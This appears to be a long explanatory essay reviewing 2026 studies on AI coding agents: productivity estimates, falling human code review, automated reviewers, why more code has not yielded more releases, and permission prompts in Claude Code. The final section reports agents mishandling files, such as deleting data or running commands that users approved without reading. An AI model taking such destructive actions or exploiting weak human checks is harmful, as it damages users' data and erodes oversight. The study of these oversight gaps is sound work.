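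The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is consistent with the refusals in the second experiment and open to the same doubt, since it measures how much people want the tools. METR considers it weak evidence, partly because an AI model had to estimate the respondents' salaries and partly because employers get much of the benefit of faster work.

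### Trials in which nobody has to give up AI

One way around the refusals is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to reduce the running time of a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on new data. With Fable 5, participants needed only about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

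Under this design, participants cannot withhold tasks or switch to less valuable ones, and they have less reason to refuse because they keep their AI tools. Counting active human time also avoids confusion over what to record while an agent runs.

But the 1.8 compares working with Fable 5 to working with Opus 4.6, not to working by hand. Suppose the two speedups multiply. If people with Opus 4.6 worked 1.5 times as fast as they would have by hand, people with Fable 5 worked 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.9 times their unaided speed, people with Fable 5 worked only about 1.6 times as fast as they would have by hand. The result also covers people and AI together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the model working better and how much from people spending less time on supervision.

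The gain could also be smaller on tasks that are harder to verify. A faster training script is unusually easy to check, because a participant can run it and read off the time. A maintainer reviewing a change to a million lines of code has no such number.

Another solution is to keep a comparison group but recruit people who do not yet depend on agents. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes such a trial, which began in March 2026. The researchers recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents, gave 400 of them access to Claude Code for two months, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

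This trial misses the keenest users of agents because its recruitment rule excluded them. METR's second experiment also missed them, because they chose not to take part. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted agents, and found that they produced more research than non-adopters. Part of that difference may have existed before they adopted agents, so simply comparing the two groups could overstate how much agents increased their output.

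A quarter of the control group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those who received Claude Code, so the trial measured the effect of offering an agent to people who could already use other AI tools. People who do not already use coding agents regularly are also becoming harder to find, because regular use among the quantitative social scientists surveyed rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. The additional projects may still lead to publications, since a paper in the social sciences often takes more than six months.

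## A company that doubled its code output and reviewed less of it

METR's second experiment missed the developers who refused to work without AI, but a company's own records include them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. By April 2026 output per developer had roughly doubled, while the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

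The unnamed company sells customer support software. It paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting how much anyone used them, and many of its repositories were new. He and colleagues therefore treat its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### Estimating the effect without a randomized trial

Developers at the company chose when to start using AI, and those who started early were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore have overstated AI's effect on the number of pull requests.

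He and colleagues instead used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares changes in groups that adopt a tool at different dates with changes in groups that have not adopted it. Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month before she started using AI in September and 30 a month afterwards, while colleagues who did not use AI went from 20 to 24 over the same period. Whatever raised their output by 20%, such as the new target, probably raised hers by about as much. Her output grew 1.5 times and theirs 1.2 times. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the estimated gain from AI is 25%. A regression makes this kind of comparison for all developers at once, whichever month they started in.

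The method assumes that without AI, the two groups' output would have changed in the same way, even if they started at different levels. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain this assumption, called parallel trends, in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* At the company, developers showed no significant upward trend relative to their colleagues before adopting AI, which supports the assumption. It would still fail if developers tended to start using AI in the same month that they decided to work harder.

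Another problem arises when developers adopt AI at different times, because a standard regression also compares new adopters with people who adopted earlier. Roth and colleagues call this a "forbidden" comparison. If the earlier adopters are still getting faster because of AI, the regression subtracts that improvement from the new adopters' estimated gain. Newer estimators avoid this by comparing adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted.

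### How much AI raised output

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own metric, which counts only merged pull requests but includes months in which an engineer merged none, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level. The 246 developers active in both periods raised their output to 2.15 times its earlier level, so new hires do not explain the increase. The table compares the raw increase with several estimates of AI's contribution.

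| Measure | Rise in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw increase | 109% |
| Main estimate, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 46% |
| Average effect, one adjustment for the period after the mandate | 42% |
| Average effect, adjusted for every calendar month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator | 18% (not significant) |
| Borusyak and colleagues' estimator | 14% (p < 0.10) |

The main estimate, 1.46 times, has two parts. Output jumps by about 12% when a developer starts using AI, then rises with the number of AI-written lines the developer has accumulated. The second part is larger but less certain, because a developer who produces more for any reason will also accumulate more AI-written lines. For the first nine months after adoption, heavy users' output was about three times its level in the month before, relative to colleagues who never adopted AI. Light users gained nothing,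 but the contrast between the two groups is open to the same doubt.

The estimators in the last two rows compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted AI. By early 2026 few such developers remained, and their output was rising too. If AI caused that rise, these estimators subtract part of its effect. This is quite possible, because 36 of the 113 developers who never appeared in the logs of the two AI tools had opened at least one pull request that the company labeled AI-authored. If the approaching deadline caused the rise, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth.

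The loss of statistical significance matters less. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 staggered comparisons from 116 economics papers. Conventional and newer estimates usually had the same sign, but standard errors were on average 40% larger with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and 9% larger with Borusyak and colleagues'. A result can therefore lose significance just because the researcher switched to a less precise method. Hull's comparison supports the direction of the company's result but doesn't settle its size. Estimates by He and colleagues put the gain in the months after adoption at 1.2 to 1.4 times, depending on the method.

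AI may also have raised everyone's output at once, for example through review bots or tools outside the usage logs. He and colleagues cannot separate this from other company-wide changes, so AI may have multiplied output per developer by anywhere from about 1.5, if it caused none of the company-wide rise, to the full 2.09, if it caused all of it.

There is little sign that developers split their work into more pull requests to meet a public target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the added code was, and longer changes may partly reflect wordier code.

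Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant (p < 0.01), and it fits the slowdown that METR measured in mature repositories in 2025. However, the company's newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain the difference better than their age does.

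Spending on the tools rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, Claude Code spending went from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Claude Code therefore cost roughly $19 per pull request in April 2026, up from less than $2. This excludes spending on Cursor and the time people spent on instructions and review.

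### Where the human review went

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, more than output per developer, because the number of active developers also grew. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

He and colleagues distinguish reviews with a written human comment from silent approvals, in which a person approves the change without commenting. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with silent approvals stayed around 50%. The next table applies the published percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

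| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

A growing share of the company's pull requests received no human review, and their number rose about ninefold between early 2025 and April 2026. Among the pull requests that people did review, the share with a written comment fell from 44% to 31% over the same period.

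The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for close reading, and most of the extra work received either a quick approval or no human review.

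Automated AI review replaced human review on some pull requests and supplemented it on others. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, so at most 16% had no review at all. At least half of the pull requests without a human review had an automated one, and at least 52% of all pull requests had both.

The records do not capture all human checking. A reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. The developer who delegated the work may also have checked it before opening the pull request, and that check would not be recorded. But the share of changes that a second person visibly examined clearly declined.

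Workload may not be the only reason reviewers comment less. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell during this period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

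Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because a reviewer who had learned to trust agents would approve more of their work but inspect it just as closely. That inference is weak because, under the condition for when checking is worthwhile, a reviewer has less reason to inspect a more reliable agent's work. A rational reviewer would therefore approve more and inspect less. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the agents' code had improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of that.

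He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, those labeled AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion and received about 9% more human comments. Because this comparison is within a single month, it is consistent with the company-wide fall in commented reviews over time.

The longer reviews at this company did not involve more rounds of revision. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

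The company eventually shortened its delays by letting more work bypass close human review. During 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests, then fell in early 2026. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the cutoff for the slowest tenth peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume.

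### Whether quality suffered

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, and AI-authored ones were merged about as often as others. But a merge only shows that a change passed review, and review had become easier to pass.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after the merge. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. The number per developer rose 1.4-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. But a growing volume of new work pushes the share down, and developers with an agent may prefer to repair a faulty change rather than undo it.

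In the seven days after a developer's AI-written change was merged, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Developers seem to have been busier in general after AI-written changes, without spending an unusual share of their effort on repairs.

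This test would miss a decline that affected all code. It compares AI-authored changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, so if less review let more errors through in both, the difference between them would not change. It also misses bugs that a colleague fixed, and it cannot link a fix to the lines that caused the problem.

Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at April 2026 usage levels, more than any other type of work. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults, or they may have been repairing faults that AI had recently introduced. In the second case, part of the higher output was only needed to correct the rest. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

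These measures are least likely to detect the most serious errors. The follow-up test covers at most 14 days, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and code that nobody understands may only become a problem when someone has to change it. The measures therefore give some indication of how many errors got through, but very little of L, the cost of an undetected error in the earlier formula.

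### How well an automated reviewer replaces a person

Whether the company lost much by moving review to machines depends partly on which bugs the machines can find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 known bugs in public projects to the pull requests that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The researchers then had AI agents review the same pull requests without telling them there was a bug.

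The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. The Opus 5 version found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its reviews each cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

The human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs only because the researchers chose equal numbers of both kinds, so the benchmark doesn't measure how good people are at review. It does show how much the bugs caught by people and by agents overlap. A human and an Opus 5 agent together would have found 82.1% of the bugs, 10.2 percentage points more than the agent alone. A human and an Opus 4.6 agent would have found 68.2%, 20.5 points more than that agent alone.

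A human check is worth doing while v < (1 − p)d(L − C), where d is the share of errors that it finds. If an Opus 5 agent reviews the code first, the human check raises the share of errors found by 10.2 percentage points instead of 50, so the time worth spending on it falls by about four fifths. A check that was worth up to 30 minutes would then be worth up to about six. On this calculation, a company with a good automated reviewer has some reason to reduce human review, even if its coding agents make as many errors as before.

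The case company was probably in a weaker position, because the data end before the release of Opus 5, though He et al. do not say which models its review bots used. Automated reviewers also do worse on private code. Yang et al. tested them on 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at another company and found that performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects, and finding the rest often required knowledge of the wider system.

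Human and automated reviewers also tend to find different problems. In Yang and colleagues' data, the agents did better on severe bugs and reliability problems, while people did better on maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and change. A company that drops human review may therefore see few failures at first but have more trouble when it next has to modify the code.

The benchmark doesn't count false alarms. The Opus 5 agent wrote about six comments per pull request, and a person or another agent has to decide which ones deserve action. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) finds that, among 3,109 pull requests, those with only automated reviews were merged 45.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for those with only human reviews. Many automated comments carried little useful information. These findings don't show that automated review caused the lower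 merge rate, because people may have ignored changes that nobody wanted.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite position, that agents have made human review redundant. It argues that compulsory review gives the appearance of assurance while making reviewers the next bottleneck. The company's silent approvals and long queues lend some support to that argument. Yang and colleagues' results count against the claim that human review is redundant, since people had caught about one bug in ten that even the best agent missed. But the agents improved by 24 percentage points in five months, so that margin may not last.

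### Human review in open-source projects

That company had a public target and unlimited AI tools, so it could easily be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. It counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

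They found no comparable fall in review coverage for ordinary contributors. Throughout the period, about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a human review. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

That gap depends on the averaging method. The figures above pool all pull requests, so a few very active repositories can dominate them. When Bodkin and colleagues averaged review rates across repositories instead, weighting each repository by its number of core contributors, the gap disappeared, with both rates at about 78% in June 2026. Reviewers in a typical contributor's project do not seem to treat AI-assisted changes differently, and the pooled gap probably comes from busy repositories where AI-assisted changes get less review.

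Another study shows the same sensitivity. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in a large GitHub sample had no recorded review, and their counts imply that only 16% had a human reviewer. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, however, people reviewed about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. Of the human comments on agent-written pull requests, 26% were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on human-written ones.

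In Bodkin and colleagues' data, human review was rare mainly for 42 "fleet accounts", which each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the study, the share of their pull requests that a human reviewed fell from about half to 20% in June 2026. Part of this fall came from repositories that entered the data later. In repositories active throughout the study, the rate was still around 40%.

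With these few accounts included, monthly human review coverage fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, the same level as at the company. Without them, it barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.1%. Bodkin and colleagues defined fleet accounts by volume alone and did not check how much of the accounts' work came from AI, so these figures are evidence about automated, high-volume contribution rather than about AI specifically.

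Another analysis of public GitHub projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found human review becoming more common. Over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who had examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Agent-written changes get less independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

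These sources show more consistently that review has become thinner than that it has disappeared. In Bodkin and colleagues' data, human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 on pull requests without detectable AI use and 1.44 on those with it. Longer pull requests account for much of this drop. Among reviewed pull requests without detectable AI use, the average length rose from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while comments per pull request fell from 1.45 to 1.10. The researchers could detect AI only where it had left traces, so AI probably wrote some of these changes too.

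## Why more code has not meant as much more software

Pass-through is the share of a gain in coding activity that appears as finished software. Two large studies from 2026 found that most of the gain from AI had not passed through, or at least had not yet. At the company that He and colleagues studied, much of the extra code would have had to wait for review if reviewers had kept inspecting changes as closely as before.

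### Code and output at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. They cover about 300 million events, including code changes, tasks in the project tracker Jira and calendar meetings. They also include each firm's use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

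Like He and colleagues, Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, but they compared firms rather than developers. Before a firm buys an AI tool, it usually gathers information, gets security and legal approval and runs a small pilot, which takes some firms much longer than others. Chen and Stratton assume that these delays are unrelated to how fast a firm was growing. If well-run firms buy sooner and grow faster, the estimates are too high.

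The study separates assistants, which suggest code as a developer types or answer questions in a chat, from agents.

| Change after a firm adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (not significant) | 30% more |
| Commits (saved changes) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (not significant) | 23% more |
| Jira tasks and projects completed | slightly more (not significant) | slightly more (not significant) |

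A team closes a Jira task once its code is in use, so completed tasks are a closer measure of finished software than pull requests are. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed tasks. If pull requests rose by 23%, at most about half of that increase, and possibly none of it, led to more completed tasks.

The number of completed tasks would understate output if teams had started taking on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average predicted time. Their estimates for code and output cover everyone at a firm, including people who never opened the tool. This lowers both figures, so it doesn't explain the gap, but it makes a small rise in output harder to detect.

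Firms could also have used the time saved to employ fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its number of engineers, so some firms may have made the same amount of software with noticeably fewer engineers.

### How a queue forms at review

Chen and Stratton point to code review to explain why agents have increased code more than software. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model, AI affects how much code developers produce and how good it is, which together determine how much work reaches reviewers. If reviewers can't keep up, output grows less than code does.

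Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a week, each takes an hour to review, and its reviewers have 100 hours a week for reviews. An agent then raises the number of pull requests by 23%. The reviewers still finish 100 a week, so the team ships no more than before and the queue grows by 23 pull requests every week. After ten weeks, 230 are waiting, and the author of a new one will wait more than two weeks for a review.

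Now suppose the agent's code also needs more revision, so the average review takes 66 minutes instead of 60. The reviewers finish only 91 pull requests a week, and the team ships 9% less software than before despite writing 23% more code. If the agent's code were instead easier to review, and the average review took 49 minutes, the reviewers could handle almost all of the increase.

Which of these happens depends partly on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents in popular repositories. Relative to the same baseline, the best agent's changes had half the odds of being reverted later, while the worst agent's had 31% higher odds. Overall, the agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line than human code did, so extra volume is enough to create a queue even if quality doesn't drop.

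Most teams' reviewers have some spare time at the start, so they can review some of the extra code. If the reviewers in the example had 112 hours a week instead of 100, the team would ship 12% more, the largest increase consistent with Chen and Stratton's estimates.

Delays begin before reviewers run out of time, because pull requests arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to the end of review is 1/(μ − λ) weeks, where λ is the number of pull requests that arrive each week and μ is the number that reviewers could finish. With μ = 100 and λ = 80, the average is a twentieth of a week, or two working hours. If λ rises by 23% to 98.4, the average becomes 25 working hours. But the reviewers still get through everything, so the number of merged pull requests also rises by 23%. Longer review times therefore indicate congestion, but they don't prove that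 review is holding back output.

Some older data suggest that part of the gain is lost somewhere other than review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the software vendor Faros AI of 1,255 teams. Those that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer. Because the extra pull requests were merged despite the slower reviews, a review queue cannot explain why completed tasks rose so much less. The teams had not simply split their work into smaller pieces either, since the average pull request was 154% larger.

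### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at six stages of software production, from lines of code to releases, the numbered versions that developers publish for others to use. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used Copilot.

The study compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison group because many may have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the developer's own earlier average. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

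| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are the sums of the columns. The autonomous agents could not publish releases, so they add nothing to the releases figure. By these figures, the percentage increase in releases was about a sixth of the increase in commits.

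Developers may adopt a tool just as they are starting a busy period, which would make any tool look useful. To see how large this bias could be, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a widely used non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of interactive agents.

The release figures may exaggerate the drop. They include only the minority of developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, so they leave out anyone who published a first program with an agent's help. The developers included may also be more active than the rest, and AI raised commits less among active developers. But interactive agents raised commits by 62% even in the most active quarter of developers, three times the increase in releases, so a difference in activity can't account for the whole gap.

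The second is that a release has no fixed size. A developer who still publishes once a month but puts twice as many features into each version has doubled her output without publishing more often. Chen and Stratton could check whether tasks had grown, but Demirer and colleagues had no similar measure for releases.

### Why faster coding has a ceiling

Demirer and colleagues describe production as a chain. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further work, such as checking or testing. Suppose that one stage's output grows by a factor A while the amount of work put into the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor

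G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage delivers 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material from the previous stage can make up for a shortage of work at the current stage. If σ is below 1, material and work are complements, and extra code is of little use without more people to check it.

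Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so its effects at later stages show how a gain travels along the chain. The values that fit best are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3:

G = (0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting this figure into the formula and repeating the calculation for each stage gives increases of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%, fairly close to the measured 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

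G cannot exceed 1.59 however large A becomes, and little of that gain remains after four more stages. Even a tool that wrote unlimited code instantly would therefore raise releases by only about 9%, almost the same as the model's prediction for autocomplete. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also have saved work at later stages, for example by preparing commits or summarizing changes for reviewers. Demirer and colleagues expect pass-through to rise as AI takes over more of those stages.

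The ceiling is less certain than the general pattern. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized, and they fitted its two parameters to only five numbers. They also hold the work at later stages constant, although a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

A simpler calculation, in a blog post also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), gives a much higher limit. It uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. The effects of autocomplete on commits and releases fit a process in which AI speeds up 35% of the work. If that 35% took no time, releases would rise by 54%. Both calculations imply that faster coding alone cannot raise output indefinitely, but their limits differ by a factor of six.

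### Microsoft's rollout and open-source projects

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) suggests that review was much less of an obstacle at Microsoft. In early 2026 the company offered its engineers two agents that run in a text terminal, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, studied engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tool, based on engineers who used neither.

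Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than expected (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis with an invented rollout date in October 2025, they found no effect, which suggests that the adopters' merged pull requests were not already growing faster than their colleagues'.

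The adopters' extra pull requests were merged, so they did not get stuck waiting for review. But reviewing them may have taken time away from other work, so engineers without the tools may have waited longer for reviews and merged fewer pull requests. If so, comparing the two groups would overstate Microsoft's overall gain.

The agents may also have freed some time for review. One senior developer told the researchers that each exchange with the tool took 10 to 15 minutes, which was useful because "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task", such as reviewing pull requests. Review capacity may therefore be less fixed than in the example above.

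In open-source projects, the gain in commits from adopting an agent depended on whether developers were already using AI. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, examined 401 repositories in which an agent was the first visible AI tool and 117 in which developers had previously used an AI-assisted editor such as Cursor. Commits rose by 36% in the first group and 3% in the second, relative to similar repositories that had not adopted agents. The 3% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 14% fewer commits to 23% more, but the difference between the groups is probably too large to be chance.

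The result is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's, because engineers there had used Copilot in their editors for several years and still merged more pull requests once they had agents. The open-source data end in November 2025, and agents may have improved since then, which could explain part of the difference. The open-source maintainers may also have had less time to deal with an agent's contributions, because the repositories that already used AI editors were more popular and handled about three times as many pull requests on average.

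*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, suggests that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse in mature projects. The open-source figures support this only if "mature" means large and popular rather than old, because the repositories that gained most were on average almost a year older than the others.

Code also became more complex after agents were introduced, by 35% in projects that started with an agent and by 43% in those that started with an AI editor. In the second group, complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent-written pull request, so agents may not have caused all of the increase. More complex code may also take longer to review.

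### Review, demand, low-value work or delay

Review is the best-supported explanation for why more code inside firms has not led to much more finished work, because Chen and Stratton observed both longer reviews and little or no increase in completed tasks. But the two may have had separate causes. Testing whether longer reviews held back output would require a change in review capacity unrelated to AI, such as a firm hiring more reviewers while its use of agents stayed the same, and none of these studies had one.

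Demand matters more once software is on the market. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps and measured how much people used them in their first three months. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new Android apps recovered modestly after years of decline. Yet total use of each month's new apps, measured by ratings for Apple and downloads for the other two, stayed flat or fell.

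People may ignore the new apps because the apps are poor, or because users don't have time to look through twice as many. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. In both cases the apps were released, so weak demand cannot explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

Demirer and colleagues also doubt that the new apps serve small groups of users especially well, because the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if the number of new apps doubles, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third, even though their share fell from 21% to 14%. Some people may have switched to an app that suits them better, which would not increase total use.

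Developers may also be using agents for work that nobody urgently needed. Several Microsoft engineers said they now did things they would once have skipped, and one mentioned splitting a huge test project into five files. Such a change adds commits and a merged pull request, and it may save time later, but it doesn't give customers a new feature. In a post on an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's study, Jellyfish says that many companies keep AI away from important projects and use it for bug backlogs and maintenance. If teams don't record such work as Jira tasks, the pattern Chen and Stratton found would appear even without a shortage of reviewers.

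The last possibility is that the gains are real but late. Most of the agents in these studies had been available for about a year or less when the data ended. In Demirer and colleagues' data, commits jumped as soon as developers adopted an interactive agent, but releases rose gradually over the following months. Firms may also need time to work out where AI is useful. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, researchers told some firms how others had reorganized their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for it than the rest, so startups had apparently been missing many useful applications. If delay is the main reason for low pass-through, completed tasks should rise first at the firms that adopted agents earliest, even if they hire no more reviewers.

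## What people catch when an agent asks for permission

Code review, which became less thorough as output rose, checks an agent's work after it is finished. Developers can also supervise an agent while it works by using permission prompts, which make the agent wait for a person to approve or refuse an action, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. In the same post, Anthropic announced that the check would replace most prompts by default.

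### What a permission prompt asks of a developer

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer that can do anything from listing files to deleting them. Even if the agent's pull request is flawless, such actions can do harm that never shows up in the code, such as deleting a colleague's data or sending a password to an outside server.

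Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its requests without close review. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review. The share among other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

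Answering one permission request takes seconds, but a long task can produce dozens. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that reading them all defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the paper's survey, 48% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a decline called approval fatigue. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "I stopped caring".

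Reading a prompt closely may not be enough to judge it. Most prompts show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as the least informative way to present a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. The paper analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do.

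### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful user will also approve most prompts if most requests are safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read them, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many click without reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 990, or 99%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30, which could include all ten dangerous requests or none.

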